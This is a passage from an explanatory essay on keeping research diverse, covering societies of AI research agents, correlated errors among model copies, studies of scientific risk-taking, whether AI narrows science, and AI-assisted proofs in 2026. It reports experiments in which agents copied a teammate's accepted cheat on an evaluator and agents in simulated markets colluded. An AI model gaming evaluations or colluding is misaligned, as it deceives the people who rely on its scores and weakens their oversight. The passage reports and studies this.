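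The second comparison found a much larger gap. It covered 125 agent studies and 166 human papers on continual learning (teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones), which was the agents' most popular subject. The human papers had been accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of these, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that outperformed the best existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test set-up that the agent had built itself.

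This comparison is unfair to the agents, because conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty, while nobody had selected the agents' studies in the same way. Selection could account for a good part of the gap. The researchers also observed that when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use, and selection is less likely to explain that difference.

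The agents did not build much on one another's work either. Citation chains were no longer than those in a random baseline, which suggests that the shared server stored many results but the agents used few of them as stepping stones.

In controlled trials from the same project, the researchers showed agents one another's scores, and the agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This resembles Zollman's fully connected group, except that his agents change their minds because they have combined all the evidence, whereas a score mainly shows who is ahead. Agents that copy the leader may be converging on the basis of very little data. This does a lot of harm if the early leader was merely lucky and does not have the best approach.

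### Duplicated ideas and copied habits

Agents can also produce similar ideas before they see anyone's results. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite an earlier study in which only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas from language models (5%) were not duplicates. A stricter definition of a duplicate would raise that percentage, and people asked for thousands of ideas would presumably repeat themselves too.

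Newer models seem to do better. In a large study where working scientists rated AI-generated ideas, models without extended reasoning produced a "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range (Evans, 2026, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*). None of the models spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more readily.

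The effect of variety on a research agent's results is less clear. In 2025, Alexis Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied agents on MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions. Agents that considered more varied ideas tended to do better, and when the researchers changed the amount of variety experimentally, more variety improved performance. Zou and colleagues found no link between variety and performance, perhaps because their agents only had to improve a working program. Agents in the competitions have to choose an approach from scratch, so a poor first choice does more harm.

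Cheating can spread between agents just as ideas do. Sumer Vaid reported in November 2026 on 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A population that shares everything can therefore converge on a way of fooling the evaluator as easily as on a good method, and the problem would be hard to notice because scores would still be rising.

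### Why copies of one model are not independent researchers

Zollman's agents start with randomly chosen opinions, so some of them usually favour B from the beginning. Copies of one model may all start with the same opinion. If a researcher is equally likely to start out favouring A or B, the chance that ten independent researchers all favour A is 1 in 1,024. For ten copies that share one opinion, it is 1 in 2. If they all favour A, none of them ever tries B, whether they form a ring or share everything, because restricting communication can only preserve variety that already exists.

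Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges make errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 100 is worth 4.8 independent judges, and a panel of 1,000 is worth 4.98. Adding copies can never bring the figure above 5.

Maier describes shared blind spots of this kind among the 936 agents, many of which ran on the same model families. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Human researchers often make the same mistake, and their errors are also correlated, though to a different degree, because they share textbooks and teachers.

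The similarity between copies hardly matters for some work. A hundred copies that run the same experiment with different random numbers collect as much data as a hundred people would. The similarity is a problem when the copies have to decide which experiment to run or what its result means.

Copies have one advantage over people in Kitcher's problem, because an operator can assign them to different approaches. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who could send scientists wherever the community needed them, and then looked for incentives that would have the same effect without a monarch. The operator of a group of agents has nearly that power, and Wen and colleagues used it with good results when they assigned their agents different starting directions. However, operators generally don't know how promising every approach is, as Kitcher's monarch did.

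### Mixing models

The simplest remedy is to use models from several developers. The formula above suggests that this could help more than adding agents. If mixing models lowers the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1, a panel of 100 is equivalent to 9.2 independent judges instead of 4.8. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents, draws its review panels from different model families where it can, according to *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026).

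*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents from different families choose their own directions without a coordinator. The agents worked on 12 construction problems and two further case studies, and obtained new results on five problems. These results are evidence that a mixed group can do original work, but not that it did so because it was mixed.

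Mixing language-model agents from different families also has limits. Asaria and colleagues note that these agents start out similar, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

### Delaying what agents share

In the ring example, limited sharing kept the group from abandoning B. A delay can do the same. Suppose the four agents keep their first results private for one more round. The unlucky one gives up on B, but the other three continue, and each again gets 6 successes in 10 trials. When all four finally share, they have 37 successes in 70 trials. Their estimate for B is 39/73, or 0.534, so everyone uses B.

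Asaria and colleagues have their agents wait until periodic conferences to present results, which gives different approaches time to develop before anyone can see which is ahead. The Station similarly isolates new agents for a while.

The drawback of delay is that agents working in isolation can't improve on one another's results. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) emphasized this problem in *AgentRxiv*, before Schmidgall worked on the larger study, and built a shared server for agents' reports. Rosenstock and colleagues' figures for large groups also suggest that slow communication can waste a great deal of time. A compromise would be to share code and data immediately but withhold the rankings, since seeing one another's scores made agents crowd together.

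### Reserving money for unpopular approaches

A funder who followed Kitcher's example would pay for eight model-builders regardless of what the other twelve thought of them. Reserving a budget this way lets everyone share all their results, because a discouraging result can't immediately end the work. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend something similar.

Asaria and colleagues have tried a version of this with, by their count, about ten thousand agents. A few hundred are principal investigators, each directing a group. A human "mayor" announces calls for proposals and sets a budget for each, but doesn't tell any investigator what to work on. Some investigators act as mavericks, some as followers, and some as sceptics who compete for money to check other groups' results. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the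 work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk.

The first research direction was to improve the training of language models. The call named no technique, but the laboratories converged on growth, which builds a large model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computation, but not all of the others that tested it agreed. The mayor wrote each new call in response to the latest papers, so the calls narrowed as well. A community designed for variety concentrated on one technique within a few rounds. This may have been justified, because growth looked promising and the system also funded groups to challenge it.

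The judge of boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the other two judges. Either few proposals were bold or this judge was too harsh. If it was too harsh, using a separate judge for boldness could hurt the proposals it was meant to help. Proposals that are easy to write cause another problem, since one small call attracted almost a hundred of them.

Reserved budgets also need protection from the kind of cheating that Vaid observed, and asking agents to behave well may not prevent it. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written instruction not to collude did not reliably reduce it.

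### Running the same community twice

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with an unorganized group or a central planner with the same computing budget. They cite a small earlier study where 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than 16 independent agents with an equal budget.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes to make such comparisons routine. Human institutions differ in people, money and history all at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. With AI agents, a researcher can start several similar populations and vary only who sees the scores, how often the agents meet or how much money is set aside. But the results will depend on the choice of tasks. If the approach that leads early is also the best one, a population that concentrates on it will win every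 comparison, and variety will look like a waste of money.

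## What studies of working scientists show about freedom and narrowing

Researchers can seldom run controlled experiments on how scientists work, so most studies compare people or papers that already differ and then try to adjust for the differences. They examine whether scientists discover more when their funders let them change direction, and whether AI is narrowing research.

### Funding people instead of projects

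The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, funds biomedical researchers and lets them change topics. In the 1990s, it appointed them for five years at a time. The first review was lenient, and researchers who lost their appointment got money to wind down their work. An ordinary grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist described in advance. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this contrast to test Manso's theory that people explore more when a contract tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

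The study compared how output changed for 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants. It gave more weight to prize winners whose records made them likely candidates for the institute.

The appointed scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than the scientist's own least-cited work from before the appointment. Their keywords were newer and changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their papers.

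The main difficulty is selection, because the institute tries to pick scientists who are about to do great work. Its judges may know things that don't show up in a publication record, and weighting can't correct for that. Azoulay and colleagues reply that a rising star should produce more hits but not more flops. But a rising star who published more of everything could produce much the same pattern. If total output rises by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flop hardly changes, while the share that become hits rises by about 41%. The change of topics is better evidence of exploration, because a scientist can become more successful without changing subject.

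An appointment also brings prestige and money. Prestige could attract citations by itself, so Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang later looked at papers that scientists had published before their appointment, whose quality the appointment could not have affected. Citations to these papers rose only slightly and briefly. Money is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of freedom.

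The study is still the best evidence that freedom helps, and its estimates are causal if the weighting accounted for every relevant difference between the two groups. But it covered only elite scientists, so it doesn't show what would happen if a funder gave average scientists the same terms. The appointed scientists could also change their objectives but didn't have to work without any. Their approach was closer to that of the Picbreeder users who dropped one aim for a better one than to novelty search.

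### How often scientists take risks

Most biomedical papers stay close to what is already known. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013, final version 2015) measured this in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, using 6.46 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same paper. A repeat is a link that an earlier paper had already made, a new link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a jump involves a chemical that no earlier paper had covered. They also split repeats and new links by whether they stayed within a cluster of related chemicals or bridged two clusters, which gives five strategies.

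The table combines the clusters. For the citation figures, a paper counts as a jump if it contains at least one new chemical, and as new if it contains a new link but no new chemical.

| Strategy | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per paper in three years | Success rate needed to break even, relative to a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | 1 |
| New link | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 |
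| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. A project's expected citations are its chance of success multiplied by the citations it receives if it succeeds, so a new link has the same expected citations as a repeat when its chance of success is 8.38/11.00, or 0.76, times as high. If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, new links would have to succeed 61% of the time to match them, and jumps 52% of the time.

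Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed often enough for the extra citations to make up for the risk, and conclude that a scientist who only wants citations should stick to repeats. Their claim about the risk is a judgement, because their data contain no failed projects and they could not measure success rates. They did measure the extra citations, and also found that citation counts varied more among risky papers, so the rewards were at least less predictable.

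Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take the risk for a chance at fame. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used jumps and new links within a cluster more often than other scientists did. This evidence has the same weakness as the history of the Picbreeder skull, since looking at prize winners leaves out the scientists who took the risk and failed.

The balance between strategies hardly changed in 25 years, while the number of untried links between chemicals rose from 22 times the number of known links in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. From this, Foster and colleagues infer that scientists increasingly concentrated their attention on established knowledge. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, and most pairs presumably have nothing interesting to do with each other. The number of untried pairs is therefore a poor measure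 of how many good opportunities scientists missed.

Kitcher's selfish chemists spread out because a neglected method offered each of them a better chance of the prize. If Foster and colleagues are right, ordinary credit is poor at spreading scientists out in biomedicine, because they need a steady supply of papers to keep their jobs. Foster's group recommends funding people instead of projects, as the Hughes institute does. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, James Evans says scientists could then spread risk over several projects, as an investor does. Daniele Fanelli, a Stanford researcher who commented on the group's work for Inside Science, agreed with the recommendations but doubted the reasoning behind them. An observational study can't show whether scientists are cautious because of how institutions treat them or because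 caution is a sensible choice.

### How to find AI in 41 million papers

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI, not its development.

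To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained two copies of the language model BERT, one on titles and one on abstracts, to recognize papers from AI journals and conferences, and averaged the two results. The system had an F1-score of 0.875 on a sample of papers that experts labelled by hand. A score of 1 would mean that it found every paper that used AI and made no false identifications. The system identified 310,957 papers as using AI, 0.75% of the total.

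Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that physicists who used AI received 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the others.

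Much of these gains may come from how AI users are counted. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues class a scientist as an AI user if they have published any AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, 7% of scientists with ten papers would count as AI users, compared with 53% of scientists with 100 papers. AI users would then have published more even if AI didn't help them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, and took this as a sign that AI itself contributes. That comparison accounts for differences in early success, but not for the extra chances to be counted as an AI user that come from publishing more later.

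### Measuring the ground that papers cover

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a language model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so each paper becomes a point in a space where distance stands for difference of subject. They then took these steps:

1. Draw 1,000 AI papers at random from one discipline.
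2. Average their embeddings to find the centre, c.
3. Find the distance from c to the farthest paper. This is the sample's knowledge extent: KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i.
4. Do the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI.
5. Repeat everything 1,000 times and compare the medians.

The median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

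They also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. If n papers cite it, and there are k citations among those n papers, then

engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

If ten papers had nine of the 45 possible citations among themselves, their engagement would be 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for papers that cited AI work, or about seven citations instead of nine in this example. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on one another's results. Similarly, the agents in the society of 936 AI scientists shared a server but rarely built on one another's studies.

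Low engagement among papers that cite the same AI paper could instead mean that its idea has spread widely. If scientists in several fields borrow the same AI method, they will all cite the paper that introduced it but have little reason to cite each other. Another result from the same study suggests this reading. An AI paper and the papers citing it had a 3.46% larger knowledge extent than a comparable group around a non-AI paper.

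Hao and colleagues also found that the closest pair of papers with no citation between them was 76.5% closer than the closest pair with one, which they interpret as a sign of duplicated work. But their sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one. The smallest distance in a larger group is usually smaller, so part of this difference comes simply from the number of pairs.

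### Narrower AI papers or a narrower science?

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a change over time. Even if every AI paper were about the same protein, the other 99.25% of papers could still cover as many topics as before. Science as a whole narrows only if AI draws scientists away from other topics they would otherwise have studied, and the comparison can't show whether this happens. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

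Knowledge extent is also an imperfect proxy for breadth, because it depends only on the paper farthest from the centre. Suppose four papers lie at distances of 7, 7, 7 and 8 from their centre, and another four at 3, 3, 3 and 9. The second group has the larger knowledge extent, although most of its papers are bunched together. Hao and colleagues therefore also measured entropy, which is high when papers are spread evenly, and found that it was lower for AI papers too.

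A more serious problem is that AI papers share a method. Their abstracts use many of the same words, such as "neural network", which may bring their embeddings closer together even when their subjects differ. A fair test would compare them with papers that share a different method, such as electron microscopy. If those papers were just as tightly grouped, the contraction would have little to do with AI.

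In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) found a similar pattern without using embeddings. They classified over 227 million works by topic and calculated what share of each field's work fell into its five most common topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for work that used AI. Since two such different measures agree, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of embeddings. But this result, like the earlier one, is a correlation, and some topics in the database, such as "Machine Learning in Materials Science", consist of AI papers by definition, which would raise the figure.

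Castro-Torres and colleagues also tested how well abstracts reveal whether a paper used AI. Among some 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, they found AI methods in 2.1% using abstracts and in 7.6% using the full text. Hao and colleagues used only titles and abstracts to identify AI papers, so their comparison group probably contains many AI papers. That would make the true difference between the groups larger than 4.63%, unless papers that mention AI in the abstract are unusually narrow.

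AI papers can be individually original and still be narrow as a group. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored over a million publications for both novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best on unusual combinations of existing knowledge, while papers that adapted AI to a problem did relatively better at introducing new terms. However, a biologist who cites computer science makes an unusual combination almost automatically, and once many biologists have done so, another adds little to the range of biology.

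### What earlier AI can tell us about language models

Most of the 45 years in Hao and colleagues' data came before modern language models. The most common methods in the AI papers they studied include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that dates from 1901. The researchers found similar patterns in papers published since 2023 but call this part of the analysis preliminary. Their method also misses scientists who use a chatbot to find ideas or write code and don't mention it in the abstract.

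Evidence from the language-model period on how widely scientists range across fields is mixed. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists, most of them biomedical, increasingly worked in more than one field after 2022. The increase was larger among those whose papers showed more signs of AI writing. These scientists had already tended to explore more, so AI may have strengthened an existing habit or merely appealed to people who had it. The finding doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because scientists can each enter a new field and still all choose the same one.

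Theoretical work suggests that stronger AI will have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things that scientists already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only when AI is capable enough. If this is right, figures from the era of support vector machines are a poor guide to how the AI of late 2026 will affect research, although Gans's models don't establish how capable AI must be for this shift to happen.

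### The pull of data

Hao and colleagues propose that AI draws scientists towards problems that already have a lot of data, because it gives the best results there. They found that AI use in a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relation to the topic's inherent popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. Machine learning researchers similarly concentrate on a few popular datasets.

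Economists call this kind of pull the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested it on the search for genes involved in human diseases. Comparing well-studied genes with neglected ones would not establish the effect, because scientists may have studied the first group for good reasons. The researchers instead used the fact that some human genes happen to have close counterparts in laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so scientists collected data on them first.

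Diseases for which this early work found a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which it found none. A decent early result apparently kept scientists from looking for a better one, much as a hill-climbing algorithm gets stuck at a local optimum. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The estimate is causal if similarity to mice affects breakthroughs only by changing where scientists look first. That assumption may not hold, because genes that evolution has preserved in both species tend to have important functions.

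A laboratory experiment avoids this problem. Hoelzemann and colleagues had people search among projects of unknown value, and told some of them the value of one attractive project that was not the best. People with this information earned less and made fewer breakthroughs. They more often left the exploring to others, so the group collected less new data. The effect is clearly causal, but the participants were playing a game, and the researchers had chosen to reveal a misleading project.

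The two tests make it more plausible that existing data can mislead a whole field, but neither involved AI, so they don't show whether AI makes the problem worse. If data are the cause, the remedy is to collect more in neglected areas, as Hao and colleagues recommend. They would like AI to help scientists run experiments and make new kinds of observation, not just analyse existing data.

### Scientists rate ideas from AI

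Language models could also narrow research through the ideas they suggest. Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues studied this in their 2026 survey, where they found a "hivemind" among some models. Evans also co-wrote the studies of research strategies and of AI papers, so much of the evidence on narrowing comes from him and his collaborators. The finding by Castro-Torres and colleagues is valuable partly because it is separate from this work.

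The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each one, a language model extracted the research question and its background, leaving out the scientists' own hypothesis. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from this material. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists to rate five of the hypotheses generated from their own paper. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The response rate was only about 6%, but participants closely resembled the other invitees in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI.

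The hivemind result came from models without extended reasoning. Reasoning models gave more varied answers, though it is unclear from the data whether their answers were more varied than people's. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that mixing developers may add less variety to a group of agents than hoped. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and reasoning is now standard in leading models, so the hivemind result may already be out of date.

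Even the models that could search the web proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or relationship, less often than people did. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since scientists seldom publish null results. But the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors already knew the results, and some may have written "we expected no difference" after finding none. The models had only the question and its background, so the comparison probably exaggerates how often people propose null hypotheses in advance.

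Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. An increase of 0.1 in text similarity, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, raised a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea by 0.13 points out of nine, even when they rated its quality the same. Scientists also judged similar ideas more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. Including these indirect effects, the total increase was still small, at roughly 0.23 points. Scientists gave an idea's probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty.

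This preference may be reasonable rather than a bias, because the scientists had already tested their own ideas. Someone whose study supported a hypothesis has good reason to think that a similar one is true. Either way, the preference could narrow research even if AI proposed a wide range of ideas, because people would tend to pick the familiar ones.

### Fewer null results after ChatGPT

Bao, Evans and colleagues then looked for signs of these tendencies in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They trained a program to recognize null claims and measured the share of abstracts that contained none. That share had been falling for years, perhaps because reforms encouraged scientists to report null results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it rose sharply, enough to cancel the earlier fall. The rise was greater in medicine, where AI use is more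 common. Embeddings of the papers showed that medical research at first spread over a wider area and later contracted.

The study compares before and after ChatGPT, with no control group of scientists who lacked access to it. The greater rise in medicine fits the idea that AI was responsible, but two fields are too few to establish it, and medical research was also changing for other reasons as the pandemic receded. The researchers also built a simulation in which AI suppresses null results and gives many studies the same errors. The simulation shows how these effects could damage a field's knowledge, but because the researchers assumed the effects, it can't show that they are happening.

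A change in writing could also explain part of the rise. A scientist who asks a chatbot to shorten an abstract may lose the sentence about a comparison that showed no effect, even though the study and full paper are unchanged. Readers who rely on abstracts would still be misled, but scientists would not be asking narrower questions. Clinical trials offer a way to separate the two explanations, because researchers often have to register what they will measure before they begin. If null results have disappeared from the abstracts of registered trials but not from their full results, AI has changed how scientists report their research more than what they study.

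## What AI agents achieve with checkable targets, and which questions get one

Most of the scientists in those studies chose their own questions and used AI to help answer them. In autumn 2026, AI systems, some working alone and some with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, and disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. All four were checkable targets, because a computer can verify a formal proof step by step. These famous problems had also defeated specialists for many years, so they are awkward cases for the view that ambitious objectives usually mislead.

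### Equations, permanents and polyhedra

In October, an internal OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns long lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic where numbers wrap round after a large prime p, as hours do on a clock. If some assignment satisfies every equation, a computer can find it easily, because choosing a value for one variable fixes the others in turn. A few faulty equations spoil this method, since every value after a faulty one may be wrong. Subhash Khot conjectured that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, as Aaronson explains in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nearly all specialists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. If they are right, the conjecture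 implies that for many optimization problems no efficient algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximations.

VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A 10-by-10 table has 3,628,800 such products, and the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but nobody knew whether the permanent had one too. This question is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is settled.

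Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, for some constant c. A polynomial such as nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n times its own cube root, and that cube root grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. The permanent therefore has no shortcut like the determinant's.

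Warren Hirsch asked whether you can always walk between any two corners of a polyhedron with n flat faces in d dimensions by following at most n − d edges. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5% more, so attention moved to the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in n and d always limits the number of edges needed. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists disagreed about whether it was true. OpenAI has now disproved it, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

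### New ideas from a fixed target

A search with a fixed target can depart from familiar methods, as it did in the Unique Games proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof introduces a completely new code. A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Earlier attempts had relied on two others, the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

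The proof of VP ≠ VNP also departed from the approach that specialists had planned. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had set out a programme for separating the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry and representation theory. According to Fortnow on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and handles one by diagonalization, a technique Fortnow had surveyed in 2000.

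Other results overturned common beliefs. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI notes that mathematicians had long thought arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, until its model found a family of better ones in May 2026. In October, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used an idea from an Anthropic model to refute a half-century-old conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. The conjecture was that this takes about n² steps, but n^1.9992 are enough.

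Believing that a problem is hard can keep people from trying easy approaches. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician quoted by The Decoder, made a similar guess about a 50-year-old problem that an OpenAI model had solved. He suggests that a person would have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and given up, while the model kept trying small variations. A proof checker accepts a valid argument whether or not anyone thought it was promising, so a checkable target can help unfashionable ideas survive, as the ImageNet score did for neural networks.

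### The stepping stones to the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. This puts the tightest possible limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof on 20 November as code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

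Alpöge says the argument developed from one that Stepanov used for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. One stepping stone was an argument that OpenAI had published even though another method gave a strictly better result, so a search that kept only the strongest result would have discarded it. Alpöge recognized this argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

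Alpöge then combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding full problem. Claude supplied many of the remaining steps. The most surprising step replaced multiplicity with a chain of about √X transformations, called theta lifts, for numbers up to X. The goal never changed, but the search still used a second-rate result from someone else's work.

### How far this answers the case against ambitious objectives

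An ambitious goal should be hardest to reach when nobody can break it into problems that people know how to work on. This was the test kingcnut used to distinguish the Moon landing from building a computer in 1850. The Riemann hypothesis seemed to fail this test. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem was beyond current AI and guessed that people and AI might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. It refutes the strong claim that aiming at such a goal is self-defeating.

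Unlike stories of great discoveries, the October release includes a count of the failures, which gives some idea of how often such aims succeed. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, with a single attempt of about three hours on each, and solved 372, or roughly 9%. OpenAI chose the problems, presumably with some thought to what its model could handle, so the rate may not apply to open problems in general.

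Success was much more common on easier targets. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but not published. Referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten problems in the second batch. The comparison is rough because the systems differed and several could try each First Proof problem. But it fits Stanley and Lehman's view that modest objectives often work and ambitious ones usually fail.

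Their advice to avoid ambitious objectives fits less well. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing on each problem it solved. A human mathematician could lose a decade to a problem that leads nowhere, but a laboratory loses only three hours before it can try another, so a 9% chance of success is well worth taking.

The argument about stepping stones holds up better. People posed all these questions and built the theory around them. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of that theory came from people working on related hypotheses, as Stepanov was, and some from people working on other things. The AI searches started from ideas that had not all come from pursuing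 a single objective.

Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to how the chess computer Deep Blue searched deeply through possible moves. He says that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If that is right, a targeted search may still fail where the necessary theory doesn't exist. Fortnow thinks P versus NP is such a case, and compares using language models to solve it to cavemen working together to reach the Moon. Tao's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis is a reason not to rely too heavily on such judgements.

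### Why a proof checker makes a long search possible

Lean's kernel, its small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. A search can therefore produce thousands of wrong arguments that no one has to read. Some results are easy to check even without Lean. Alpöge's July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions are reversible, fits in one social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains.

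Checking by hand is far slower. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

Checking only finished proofs gives a searcher little guidance along the way, so unfinished arguments need other tests. According to Anthropic's record of a 54-hour session on the Riemann hypothesis, a coordinating agent gave each sub-agent a target and asked for a control case, a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that worked equally well for that function had to contain a mistake, so the agents could discard bad ideas long before they had a complete proof.

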